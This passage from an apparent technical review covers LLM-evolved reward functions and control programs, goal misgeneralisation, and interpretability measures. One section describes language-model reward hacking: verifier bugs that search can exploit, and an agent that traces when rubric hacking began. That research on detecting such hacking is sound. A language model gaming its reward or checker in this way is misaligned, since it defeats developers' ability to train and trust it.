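The trained policies differed in much the same way. Without the instruction, the robot averaged 1.83 m/s in simulation but dragged its hip and three of its feet along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the instruction, it averaged 1.70 m/s in simulation and 1.21 m/s in the real world.

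A careful reader could have noticed that the second reward did not discourage a low body, but was unlikely to predict this particular gait. The experiment compares only one final reward from each prompt, so some of the difference may be due to chance. People had included posture in the prompt, with the exact height, so the search did not discover that posture matters.

Even the better reward did not determine how well the real robot ran. Ma and colleagues kept this reward fixed and changed only the domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and motor strength during training to prepare a policy for differences between the simulator and the real world. DrEureka's full method first tests which values an initial policy can handle, then has GPT-4 choose ranges within those limits.

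| Variation during training | Average speed of the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's ranges within tested limits, best of 16 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4's ranges within tested limits, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| Ranges designed by people | 1.35 |
| None | 1.21 |
| GPT-4's ranges without tested limits | 0.09 |

In the last case, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motors' power protection. Someone who had read only the reward function could not have distinguished these policies from the ones that ran the whole five-metre track.

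DrEureka's full method outperformed a human-designed reward and training set-up, which reached 1.32 m/s. DrEureka also trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, and the robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the lab and over four minutes in an outdoor run.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

When a policy earns a high reward in an unintended way, as the squat-jumping humanoid did, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors looked for this by watching policies from several reward searches. They rated whether each completed its task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected.

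On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and some of the robots flailed. To test whether the learning process caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained policies. The problem was therefore at least partly in the benchmark's reward, which a search may use to decide which evolved rewards to keep.

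Another robot had to scratch a patient's itch. Its policy did well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The policy did badly on the benchmark's separate measure of the patient's preferences.

People may miss such failures on video too. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 on simple robot arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the tasks with patients and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The force on an arm, for instance, is hard to see. The raters also agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, but the evidence from the hopping and rocking policies does not depend on them.

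In principle, a reader can find this kind of fault in the code by looking for unwanted behaviour that would earn a high reward. But that behaviour is hard to think of, and a policy tries far more movements during training than a person could imagine, so training often exposes the loophole first.

### A correct reward and a different goal

Even a reward function without loopholes may not determine which goal the policy learns. In goal misgeneralisation, a policy learns a goal that fits the reward during training but differs from the intended one, and pursues it competently in new situations.

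The classic example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward function is very easy to read.

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end. Two different goals had earned the same reward in training:

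| What the agent has learned to do | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 10 points | 10 points |
| Run to the right-hand end | 10 points | 10 points only if it happens to touch the coin |

Unlike in reward hacking, the agent loses reward in the new levels. Even a careful reading of the reward function would not reveal the problem, because the reward is correct. Someone who also read the level-generation code might notice that the coin never moves, but still could not tell which of the two goals the network had learned.

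More varied training levels made the failure less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) let a trained agent continue learning, without reward, in levels where the coin had moved, and reports that the agent went for the coin. The reward function was the same throughout, so it could not explain why some agents sought the coin and others did not.

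An evolved reward has the same weakness as CoinRun's human-written one. If a search scores its policies in the same simulated environment that it trains them in, as Eureka does, an agent that learned the intended goal gets the same score as one that learned a different goal. The scores therefore give the search no basis for favouring the reward that trains the intended agent.

### What reading the reward is good for

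Reading a reward function can reveal faults before anyone uses computing time to train a policy on it. REvolve's best humanoid reward, for example, contains a penalty that, according to its comment, encourages stability. It takes the four numbers that describe the torso's orientation and subtracts 0.05 times the variance between them at one moment, rather than their variance over time. This variance is 0.19 for an upright robot facing forwards and zero for one turned 120 degrees about a diagonal axis, so the term slightly favours a robot that has toppled over. The fault hardly matters, because the penalty is never more than 0.013, while the reward for running at a speed of 5.67 is 0.76.

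DrEureka's reward for turning a cube in a robot hand has a more obvious leftover. The code defines a weight of −2.5 for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it. As with the mistakes in Eureka's rewards, the policy still worked well, turning the cube nearly three times as far as one trained with the human-designed reward and settings. Finding a fault in the code is therefore easier than predicting whether it will affect the policy.

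A readable reward also lets a person see and change its priorities. In DrEureka's running reward, a torso 10 cm off its target height reduces the reward by the same factor as a speed 0.5 m/s off its target. An engineer who thinks this is too strict can lower the coefficient of 5 in the height term. Multiplying the whole term by 2 would double the entire reward without changing this balance. The engineer would still have to train a new policy to see the result. Ma and colleagues warn that safety terms added afterwards can outweigh the rest of a reward and make a robot too cautious to do its task.

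Details in the code, such as a target height of 0.34 metres or a collision penalty ten times as large as the one for slow driving, also show what the designer or language model was trying to achieve. The last line of the driving reward makes those two penalties equal, so a reader can see that the reward's effect differs from its intent.

Because a reward is a program, developers can also test it automatically. *HERALD* (2026) does this for rewards that train language models to search and cite sources. It checks whether the reward scores reasonable answers lower than versions edited to break the rules. A correct answer could score high enough to offset a broken record of the search, and some attacks still worked against a stricter reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested the programs that check mathematical answers, tool calls and code. It found that realistic bugs gave high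 rewards to wrong output, and that simple search and learning methods could exploit them. It recommends fuzzing each checker before training, which means running it on many automatically generated inputs.

Tests like these examine the reward function, so the policy has to be tested separately. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that compares a language model's outputs from different stages of training. In three case studies, the agent repeatedly narrowed the interval in which the outputs changed until it found when the hacking began. In a fourth, it compared only the first and last stages, which can show that hacking occurred but not when it started. The successful cases mostly involved visible shortcuts, such as repeated words or templates, and subtler shortcuts may be harder to detect.

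No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well people or language models can find flaws in evolved reward functions by reading them. The closest study is *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), in which 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between reward functions on behalf of someone else. In one condition, they also saw a measure of how well each reward function agreed with that person's preferences. The experiment tested whether the measure helped them choose, so they did not have to find mistakes in the code or predict what a trained policy would do.

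## Evolved control programs compared with neural policies

An evolutionary loop can also write the policy itself instead of a reward for training one. Two studies directly compare such programs with neural policies trained by PPO. Both conclude that the programs can compete with the networks, but the tasks are small and the comparisons have gaps.

### MLES, a loop with pictures as feedback

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced MLES, which builds on EoH, the loop that evolved one of the bin packing heuristics. MLES adds a picture of what the policy did to each candidate's code, description and score. Two of the four prompts include this picture and ask the language model to fix the policy's weaknesses or retune its constants. The other two ask for a new policy inspired by the code of several parents.

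In the first task, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft must touch down gently on a pad. The policy receives eight numbers describing the craft's position, velocity, angle, rotation speed and leg contact, and it fires one of three engines or none. The picture overlays snapshots of the craft's descent. In the second task, Car Racing, the policy receives a small colour image of the track from above and sets the steering, throttle and brake. The picture shows the car's route on a map of the track.

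MLES made 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini per run. It trained on five starting conditions for the lander and four tracks for the car, which came to 10,000 and 8,000 episodes. PPO had the same number of episodes, as did EoH and Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural method that estimates the value of each action. The car's score is the percentage of the track it covers. The lander's score is

score = 0.6 × R/200 + 0.2 × (1 − C/100) + 0.2 × S

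where R is the average reward, C the average fuel use (counted as 100 if higher) and S the share of successful landings. Hu and colleagues treat a score above 1 as a sign that every landing succeeded. The table shows averages over five runs, with ten new starting conditions or tracks for the test.

| Method | Lander, training | Lander, test | Car, training | Car, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written starting program | 0.629 | 0.653 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
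| DQN | 1.017 | 0.508 | 79.8 | 71.7 |
| PPO | 1.032 | 0.846 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| EoH | 1.053 | 0.776 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.090 | 0.819 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

In the test, PPO scored slightly higher on the lander and MLES scored slightly higher on the car. The paper gives no spread for the test scores, so the safest reading is a rough tie.

MLES ends with 16 programs, and letting them vote on each action raised the lander's test score to 0.901, above PPO's. But a person would then have to trace all 16 programs to work out a single action.

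### What the pictures and the model contribute

When Hu and colleagues removed both prompts that use pictures, the lander scored 0.629, the same as the starting program. They conclude that analysing the pictures is the main reason MLES works. However, removing these prompts also left MLES unable to revise a single program, because the remaining prompts are for writing new ones. EoH, which can revise single programs without pictures, scored 1.053. The pictures' contribution is therefore probably closer to the gap between EoH and MLES, which is small for the lander and larger for the car.

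Pictures can also show differences between policies that don't appear in their scores. On one track, an EoH policy and an MLES policy both had perfect scores. The EoH policy covered 100% of the road, but it ran wide at the last turn and needed a large correction to get back, while the MLES policy followed a sensible line.

A stronger language model mattered most when the search had no hand-written program to start from:

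| Starting point | Model | Lander, training | Car, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | GPT-4o-mini | 1.090 | 98.07 |
| Hand-written program | GPT-5-mini | 1.065 | 100 |
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 0.667 | 91.96 |
| None | GPT-5-mini | 1.013 | 100 |

With the hand-written program, GPT-5-mini matched the weaker model's final score on the car after only 346 requests, but it never matched that model's final score on the lander.

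### Reading the evolved lander

Here is the best lander program from MLES, shortened and with clearer names. The lander's position relative to the pad is (x, y), its velocity is (vx, vy), and its speed of rotation is w.

```
target_angle  = 0.5*x + 0.5*vx, limited to the range from -0.6 to 0.6
target_height = 0.3*|x| + 0.7*vy²
turn  = 1.6*(target_angle - angle) - 1.2*w
climb = 1.3*(target_height - y) - 0.4*vy
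if a leg touches the ground: turn = 0 and climb = climb - 0.4*vy
if climb > |turn| and climb > 0.10: fire the main engine (action 2)
else if turn < -0.15: action 3
else if turn > 0.15:  action 1
else: do nothing
```

This design comes from the starting program, which has the same structure with different constants and is essentially the example controller in the simulator's source code. The search's main addition is the term 0.7*vy², which raises the target height when the craft is falling fast.

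Some algebra shows what this term does. For a level craft directly above the pad, with no drift or rotation, these are the speeds of descent above which each program fires the main engine:

| Height | Starting program | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The evolved program brakes slightly earlier at high altitude and later near the ground. This makes physical sense because a craft's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. A shorter, faster descent probably also saves fuel, which raises the score. A reader can therefore understand what this part of the policy does and explain why.

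The model's own description is less useful. According to it, the new version lowers the action thresholds, but the thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 are higher than the 0.05 in the starting program. The comparison may be with the program's immediate parent, which the paper does not print. A code comment beside action 1 also mentions the right engine, although action 1 is the left engine in the function's documentation.

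### A driving program with misleading comments

The best driving program first finds the road by selecting pixels with a brightness between 60 and 200, whatever their colour. The road has a brightness of about 102 and the grass about 204, so the upper limit only just excludes the grass. A reader can predict that if the grass were just 3% darker, the program would count it as road and steer wrongly. The program also computes separate masks for grass and kerbs, but never uses them.

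It then steers towards the average position of the road pixels in the middle of the image. The throttle is harder to follow because the comments are misleading. One line adds 0.05 to the throttle, with the comment "Gradual increase on straights", but the function sets the throttle to zero every time it runs, so on a straight it stays at 0.05 rather than increasing. The exception is when the car is almost stationary, when it gets full throttle.

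According to another comment, the program reduces the throttle in turns. The throttle in a turn is 1 minus the size of the steering command, so a fairly sharp turn of 0.6 gets about 0.4, eight times as much as a straight. The two comments together suggest a car that speeds up on straights and slows down for corners, but the code does the opposite. A reader can easily confirm the mistake by checking where the throttle starts.

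The program still scored well on the measure used to select it, because lap time doesn't affect the score as long as the car covers the track before time runs out.

### A 59-line lander

In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to evolve policies for Lunar Lander. They compared the prompting methods of FunSearch and EoH with that of EvoEngineer, whose prompts also include landing statistics, an analysis of failures and hints about the task. They then ran EvoEngineer for longer, using about a million simulation steps to match PPO's budget.

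| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Success rate | Size of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9.1 | 22% | 20–35 lines |
| EoH | about 45 | 6.2 | 16% | 25–40 lines |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 66.6 | 40% | 30–50 lines |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% | 59 lines |
| PPO | – | 214 | 60% | about 10,000 parameters |

The first three rows are averages over five runs. The paper gives no spread for the longer run. Each program's score comes from ten landings, so if PPO's does too, the difference between 70% and 60% is one landing.

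Guo and colleagues argue that success rate matters more than average reward when a task can only succeed or fail. However, they count a landing as successful only if its reward is at least 200, so a safe but inefficient landing can count as a failure. If successful landings averaged 250 for both policies, PPO's failures would have averaged 160, which suggests they fell just short of the threshold, while the evolved program's would have averaged −105. A crash subtracts 100 points. Even if the program's successful landings averaged only the minimum of 200, its failures could have averaged no more than 12. PPO may therefore well be the safer policy.

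### One state through two programs

Guo and colleagues print a simplified excerpt of the evolved lander. The full version has additional rules for rotation and leg contact. The excerpt divides the descent into three phases:

```
if y > 0.6:
    brake if vy < -1.0, otherwise correct tilt and rotation
else if y > 0.2:
    if vy < -0.5:                action 2   # slow descent
    if x > 0.1 and vx > 0.15:    action 3   # correct rightward drift
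    if x < -0.1 and vx < -0.15:  action 1   # correct leftward drift
    if angle > 0.05:             action 3
    if angle < -0.05:            action 1
else:
    brake if vy < -0.2, otherwise action 3 if x > 0.1, action 1 if x < -0.1
if no rule applies: do nothing
```

In each phase, the program takes the first action whose test succeeds. For example, a level craft at x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, moving right at 0.3 and down at 0.3, is in the middle phase because of its height. It is falling too slowly to trigger the main engine, but it is to the right of the pad and still moving right, so the program takes action 3. A reader can trace this in a few seconds, so the excerpt is clearly simulatable.

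In the same state, the MLES lander has a target angle of 0.30, so `turn` is 0.48, while `climb` is −0.33. It therefore selects action 1, which fires the opposite engine.

Both programs correct a tilt the same way, using action 3 to reduce a positive angle. But when the craft is to the right of the pad, the MLES program targets a positive angle, so that the main engine pushes the craft back towards the pad. The excerpt turns the craft the other way. Because the MLES program lands reliably in training, the excerpt's drift rule is probably backwards, despite its comment. The excerpt also tests for drift before tilt, so it can repeat action 3 however far the craft has tilted.

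The suspicion could be wrong, since the full program may contain a rule that compensates. An engineer could check by swapping actions 1 and 3 in the drift rules and rerunning the simulation. A neural policy may make a similar mistake, but its 10,000 parameters contain no corresponding lines to swap.

### Evidence that people understand the programs

Neither study tested whether people could predict what a policy would do. Guo and colleagues planned to measure interpretability by the number of lines and by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, but they report only the number of lines. Their claim that engineers can inspect and change the policy is plausible, but no engineer took part in the study.

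Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students with computer science backgrounds to review the evolved programs. The students said they could understand the code and found the detailed comments particularly helpful, which is evidence that the code is readable. However, a student who relied on the comments in the driving program would have misunderstood the throttle, and Hu and colleagues do not report whether anyone noticed.

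A better test, and an easy one to run, would have been to show the students a state like the one above and ask which engine would fire, or to show them the start of a descent and ask where it would end. There was also no comparison group, such as students who watched videos of a neural policy without seeing any code. They might have predicted its behaviour just as well.

### How fair the comparison with PPO is

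Neither study reports tuning PPO for its task. Guo and colleagues used the default settings of a standard software library. Hu and colleagues used the same settings for both tasks, with a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of that library's default. A low learning rate can leave a network undertrained when the number of episodes is fixed.

The methods in the MLES study were also optimized for different objectives. MLES selected programs by the scores used to compare the methods, while PPO trained on the simulator's ordinary rewards. In Car Racing, that reward subtracts 0.1 for every frame, so PPO had to learn to drive fast as well as stay on the road. The slow driving program shows how much this difference could matter.

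MLES also started with far more information about the tasks than PPO. It had a working landing program and a driving program that already picked out the grey road, and the task description listed the approximate colours of the road, grass and car. PPO started from random weights and had to learn to detect the track from raw pixels. Starting MLES without a program removes only part of this advantage, because Lunar Lander is a popular exercise and the language model's training data probably included many solutions to it.

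The language model's existing knowledge made the search quick. On the same computer, MLES took 3 hours and 16 minutes to reach a score of 95 in Car Racing, compared with 12 hours for PPO, although MLES ran eight processes in parallel. The 2,000 model requests cost about $0.42. The comparison therefore reflects the language model's knowledge as well as the merits of code over networks.

The networks were also too large for a fair test of readability. The PPO network for the lander had 269,829 parameters in one study and about 10,000 in the other. Neither study looked for the smallest network that could perform the task, though a very small one might also be possible to analyse.

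### Games and robots in 2026

Later work covers harder tasks. *Code to Control* (2026) has a language model write the structure of a policy and tests the result on six Atari games. Its programs beat PPO on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of training. With much more training, PPO caught up on some games, but the programs stayed ahead on three. All six games together took 120 calls to the language model. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, by Kuang, Rong and colleagues, also reports Python programs that play Atari games competitively with deep reinforcement learning after far fewer interactions with the game.

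*COvolve* (2026) uses a language model to evolve policies, written as code, together with increasingly difficult environments. PPO scored close to zero in the harder environments, but the language model also failed when it had to write a policy for the hardest ones without starting on easier ones. PPO appears to have trained without that sequence too, so some of the gap between PPO and the evolved policies may come from the order of training rather than the use of code.

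*MEMENTO* (2026) reached a 97% success rate with a simulated robot arm on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and 100% on household tasks. It compared its programs with those of other evolutionary methods, not with neural policies.

The most detailed evidence comes from two-player games. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) built a collection of programs over 20 rounds. In each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program to beat the current mixture of earlier ones, either in one attempt, through repeated revision, or by evolving it with AlphaEvolve. The neural baseline used the same scheme but trained a network in each round.

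They tested the results on 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written opponents, and on 100 hands of Leduc poker (played with a six-card deck) against three. The table shows the best version of each method.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors, average | Rock-paper-scissors, worst loss | Poker, average | Poker, worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 130.2 | 66.7 | 40.4 | 19.6 |
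| Repeated revision | 159.8 | 37.7 | 43.8 | 9.8 |
| AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Neural policies | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |

Evolution produced the programs that were hardest to beat, but those made by simple revision won more against weak opponents at rock-paper-scissors. The programs far outscored the neural networks in this game, but that is weak evidence about neural policies in general, because the networks did worse than a random player, who breaks even on average. Another learning method, which Hennes and colleagues cite from earlier work, averaged 164.8 with a worst loss of 16.3, better than any of the programs on both measures.

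In poker, the evolved programs earned more on average than a near-optimal strategy, which averaged 39.8. They lost slightly to that strategy but won more than it did against an opponent who always called.

### Longer programs for harder tasks

The best poker program has about 400 lines, compared with about 120 in the program it evolved from, but parts of it are still easy to understand. Suppose the pot holds 4 units, there is nothing to call, and the program has a 20% chance of winning. Staying in without a raise is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A raise of 2 wins the 4 units if the opponent folds, and is worth 0.2 × 8 − 2 = −0.4 if the opponent calls. The program therefore bluffs if it estimates, from earlier hands, that the opponent will fold more than about 27% of the time. A reader can see from this rule that the program will bluff more often against a timid opponent.

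Other parts are misleading. According to the description at the top, the whole strategy depends on a single "bravery" parameter, but the code has no such parameter. The program also updates a variable in several places to track whether a player faces a bet in the second round, but never uses it.

The best rock-paper-scissors program, which came from repeated revision rather than evolution, has about 340 lines. It runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and weights each one's vote by the fifth power of its recent score. In the long run, a perfect predictor scores three times as much as one that guesses at random, so its vote counts 3⁵ = 243 times as much and outweighs 31 random guessers combined. A reader can explain this general strategy from the code, but simulating the program to predict a particular move is impractical, because it requires updating tables of past patterns over hundreds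 of rounds and the program breaks ties at random.

Programs also grow when they are evolved for simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. MLES started with a program that added two weighted numbers and kept the pole up for an average of 328 steps out of 500. The evolved program reached 500, but it uses five weighted terms, a forecast of the pole's angle and two emergency rules.

Guo and colleagues report the opposite trend, with the lander program shrinking from 80 lines to 59 as its score rose. But their table lists 30 to 50 lines for the shorter runs, which would mean the program grew.

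The essay *Learning Beyond Gradients* describes a further step, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits the policy along with its tests and a memory of past trials. People would then have to understand a whole software system. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether programs can handle games with much larger observations, such as Stratego and StarCraft, where neural versions of their scheme already play very well.

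## How interpretability has been measured

Neither comparison with PPO tested whether people could predict what an evolved policy would do, a common omission in the field. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, observe that researchers usually print a program and claim it is interpretable. They suspect that proper studies are rare because participants would have to be able to read code, so they used a language model as the reader instead.

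### Explaining a program and rebuilding it

Their measure is called LINT, short for LLM-based interpretability. One model, the explainer, reads a program and describes it in plain language. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to write the program again. If E(π) is the explanation of program π and R(E(π)) is the program rebuilt from it, the score for a set of n programs is

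LINT = (1/n) × the sum of B(π, R(E(π))) over all n programs

B measures how similarly two programs behave, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). Both models also receive a description of the programming language.

The explainer could defeat the test by dictating the code line by line, so its instructions call for a high-level explanation without programming jargon, though numbers are allowed. If a third model detects jargon, the explainer has to write a new explanation. The reconstructor makes five attempts, and the best one counts.

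Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on deliberately obscure programs. For each of ten simple tasks in C, such as computing factorials and sorting, they compared an ordinary program with a winning entry from a contest for obscure code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the ordinary programs correctly, for a score of 1.0, and none of the obscure ones, for a score of 0.0. This is a very easy test, because the two groups differ so much in readability. Factorials and sorting are also so familiar that a model could almost rebuild the program from the name of the task alone.

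The second test used policies for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. An automatic search produced twenty of the policies, and people wrote the other ten. Bashir and colleagues added lines that had no effect on behaviour, then measured how often the original and rebuilt programs chose the same action and how often they got the same result against ten opponents.

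| Policies | Useless lines added | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a search | 0 | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| From a search | 10 | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| From a search | 23 | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| Written by people | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Written by people | 38 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Written by people | 71 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The scores fall as the number of useless lines grows, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. They need a baseline because policies for the same map tend to resemble each other. A different policy drawn at random from the 20 matched the original's action 73.3% of the time and its result 61.5% of the time. With 23 useless lines, the explanation therefore did no better than a policy picked at random from the same set.

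LINT scores the text of a program rather than the strategy behind it. Evolved programs often contain code that has no effect, such as five of the branches in c12, so a low score may partly reflect lines that a person could delete in a few minutes. Rescoring the program without those lines would show how much of the difficulty remained.

A high score can also be misleading. According to one published explanation, units that cannot train a Worker should stay idle, but in the code they attack any enemy in range. The explanation also omits the directions in which new units should appear. The rebuilt program still contains the attack command and all the original directions, so the reconstructor must have got them some other way, perhaps by luck over five attempts or from the description of the language. A person with only the explanation would have misunderstood part of the policy.

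More fundamentally, LINT tests whether a program can be described, not whether a reader can predict what it will do. The function `steps` takes a number and counts the steps needed to reach 1, halving it if it is even, and tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The function would almost certainly score 1.0 because that description is enough to rebuild it, but someone who read the description still wouldn't know that it returns 111 for 27.

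The score also depends on the model. Bashir and colleagues warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the people meant to learn from the program, or less about an unusual programming language. A model stronger than GPT-4 might well decipher some of the contest entries, which would raise their scores without making the code easier for people to understand.

### Counting the work of a reader

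Kohler and colleagues wanted a measure that was practical to apply to tens of thousands of policies. They started with neural networks that already performed well on standard tasks and trained small policies to imitate them. In the most successful methods, the small policy acts and is then trained to match what the network would have done in each state. This produced roughly 40,000 policies of four classes: weighted sums, decision trees, trees whose tests use weighted sums, and small neural networks.

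They then unfolded each policy into plain sequential Python and measured the time it needed to choose one action and the size of the program in bytes. The time is a proxy for the work of simulating a single decision, and the size is a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. Unfolding was essential because without it, policies of the same class got almost the same measurements however many parameters they had.

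A small example shows why they needed both measurements. Suppose three policies control the car in the valley, a task with two inputs and three possible actions. The first is the policy of three weighted sums shown earlier, the second is a full decision tree seven levels deep, and the third is a network with two hidden layers of four units each.

| Policy | Multiplications for one action | Additions | Comparisons | Total | Constants in the whole policy |
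|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three weighted sums | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Tree, seven levels | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 127 |
| Network, 4 + 4 units | 36 | 36 | 10 | 82 | 47 |

The network's 36 multiplications are 2 × 4 for the first layer, 4 × 4 for the second and 4 × 3 for the outputs. Its comparisons are eight checks for negative values and two to find the largest output. The tree is by far the easiest to use for working out one action, but reading the whole policy means taking in 127 thresholds for the tree and only 47 constants for the network. This is Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to follow than a deep tree. In their measurements, Kohler and colleagues likewise found that trees chose actions faster than networks, but networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters.

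No class of policy was best on every task. On Lunar Lander, a small network balanced reward and simplicity best by both measurements, while on the Atari game Pong a tree did. Simpler policies did not always earn less reward, and in Pong only policies above a certain level of simplicity solved the game. But in Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 input numbers, none of the small policies succeeded.

Kohler and colleagues support their measurements by citing their agreement with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than equations. Only the time measurement agrees with those studies, and many of them concerned classifiers, which make one decision at a time, whereas a policy makes hundreds in a row. Working out 100 steps of the car's motion would take 700 comparisons in the tree, plus calculating the car's physics at each step.

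The counts also give all operations equal weight, although a person can compare two numbers at a glance and may need a calculator to multiply by 30.830. And they don't account for a reader's insight into what the code does. The three weighted sums take twice as many operations as the tree, but a reader who recognises the swinging motion in them hardly needs the arithmetic. Conversely, c14 has only four lines, but Herrmann and Pallez still had to run experiments to explain it.

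Kohler and colleagues acknowledge a further difficulty with evolved code. If a program contains a loop whose length depends on the input, its unfolded size varies with the input. For example, `steps` unfolds to 10 rounds for an input of 26 and 111 for an input of 27, so it has no single unfolded size.

### Asking people to predict

The study closest to a direct test of prediction used a decision tree rather than evolved code. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained a tree to imitate a PPO network that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. They showed the tree to 50 participants and asked which action it would choose in each of four game states. They recorded the answers and response times, as Kim and colleagues' definition of interpretability requires. The participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

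The tree doesn't use the positions of ghosts or pellets. Its inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, and nobody knows what they mean. The second question, for example, gives feature 2 as 6,187.5, feature 4 as 765.0 and feature 12 as 6,892.5. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier version of the project, describe a tree that uses these three features. It gives the answer in three steps:

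1. Feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is at most 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is at most 6,694.6, so go left and choose action 7.

Nobody could answer this question from the tree printed in the newer paper, because that tree first tests feature 13, which the question doesn't mention. The participants probably saw the older tree, or one very like it. This matters because the older method fitted its tree to just 36 selected states, while the newer one uses every state the network visited. Qian and Zhao had already given the same kind of test to 30 people with training in reinforcement learning.

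Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings but state no overall accuracy. They conclude that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". Even perfect answers would support only part of this conclusion, because they would show that people can compare three numbers with three thresholds, which makes the tree simulatable. A participant could answer every question correctly without knowing that the numbers came from a game or being able to say where Ms. Pac-Man was heading or why. The study also had no comparison group that watched the network play or read some other kind of policy.

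The results also carry over poorly to evolved code. The evolved landers use quantities such as height and speed, so some knowledge of physics should help a reader predict what they do. But evolved programs can also contain idle code, wrong comments and memory of earlier steps, none of which appear in a small tree. Four questions about one tree are not enough to tell which effect is stronger.

Evolved programs have one advantage when people are tested on predicting what a policy will do, because the program they study is the policy itself. A tree that imitates a network only approximates it, so a person who predicts the tree perfectly may still be wrong about the network. On Lunar Lander, one of Qian and colleagues' trees agreed with its network in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the network's reward.

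### How well readability scores agree with people

Software engineers have a longer tradition of scoring code automatically. They collect people's ratings of code samples and look for a formula that reproduces them. *Back to the Future* (Wang and Barr, 2026) compared several such formulas and two language models on 1,100 samples from six datasets. It measured agreement with people's ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the samples in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

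| Method | Average correlation with people | Lowest and highest on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Barr's formula | 0.638 | 0.540 to 0.869 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.537 | 0.206 to 0.759 |
| Best older formula | 0.528 | 0.324 to 0.751 |
| Number of statements, fewer being better | 0.361 | 0.136 to 0.590 |

The best formula combines 11 measurements, such as the number of operators per line, the length of the longest line and how improbable the names and constants are under a small language model. Wang and Barr chose these measurements using all six datasets, so 0.638 may be slightly too high. Shorter programs tend to get better ratings, but the relationship is weak (last row), so program length may be a poor measure of interpretability. Guo and colleagues used it for their evolved lander.

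Readability formulas can be badly wrong about code. One sample was a very compact program for finding the day of the week, with a table of month offsets hidden inside a string of characters. All five developers who rated it gave it the lowest possible mark, but four established formulas placed it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles for readability.

Language models err differently, by identifying flaws in code but still scoring it highly. GPT-6.1 Sol gave one three-statement code sample 18 out of 20, despite flagging a one-letter variable name, unexplained true-or-false arguments and an overlong final call. Ratings from 121 people had placed the sample near the bottom of its dataset.

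Wang and Barr also damaged good code on purpose, for instance by shortening names or inserting code that never runs. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the damaged version lower in 95.5% of Java cases and 92.7% of Python cases, so it was much better at detecting deliberate damage than at ranking ordinary code. This weakens the evidence for LINT, because Bashir and colleagues validated it only on deliberate damage. Nobody obfuscated c12 or c14, so ranking programs like them is the harder task.

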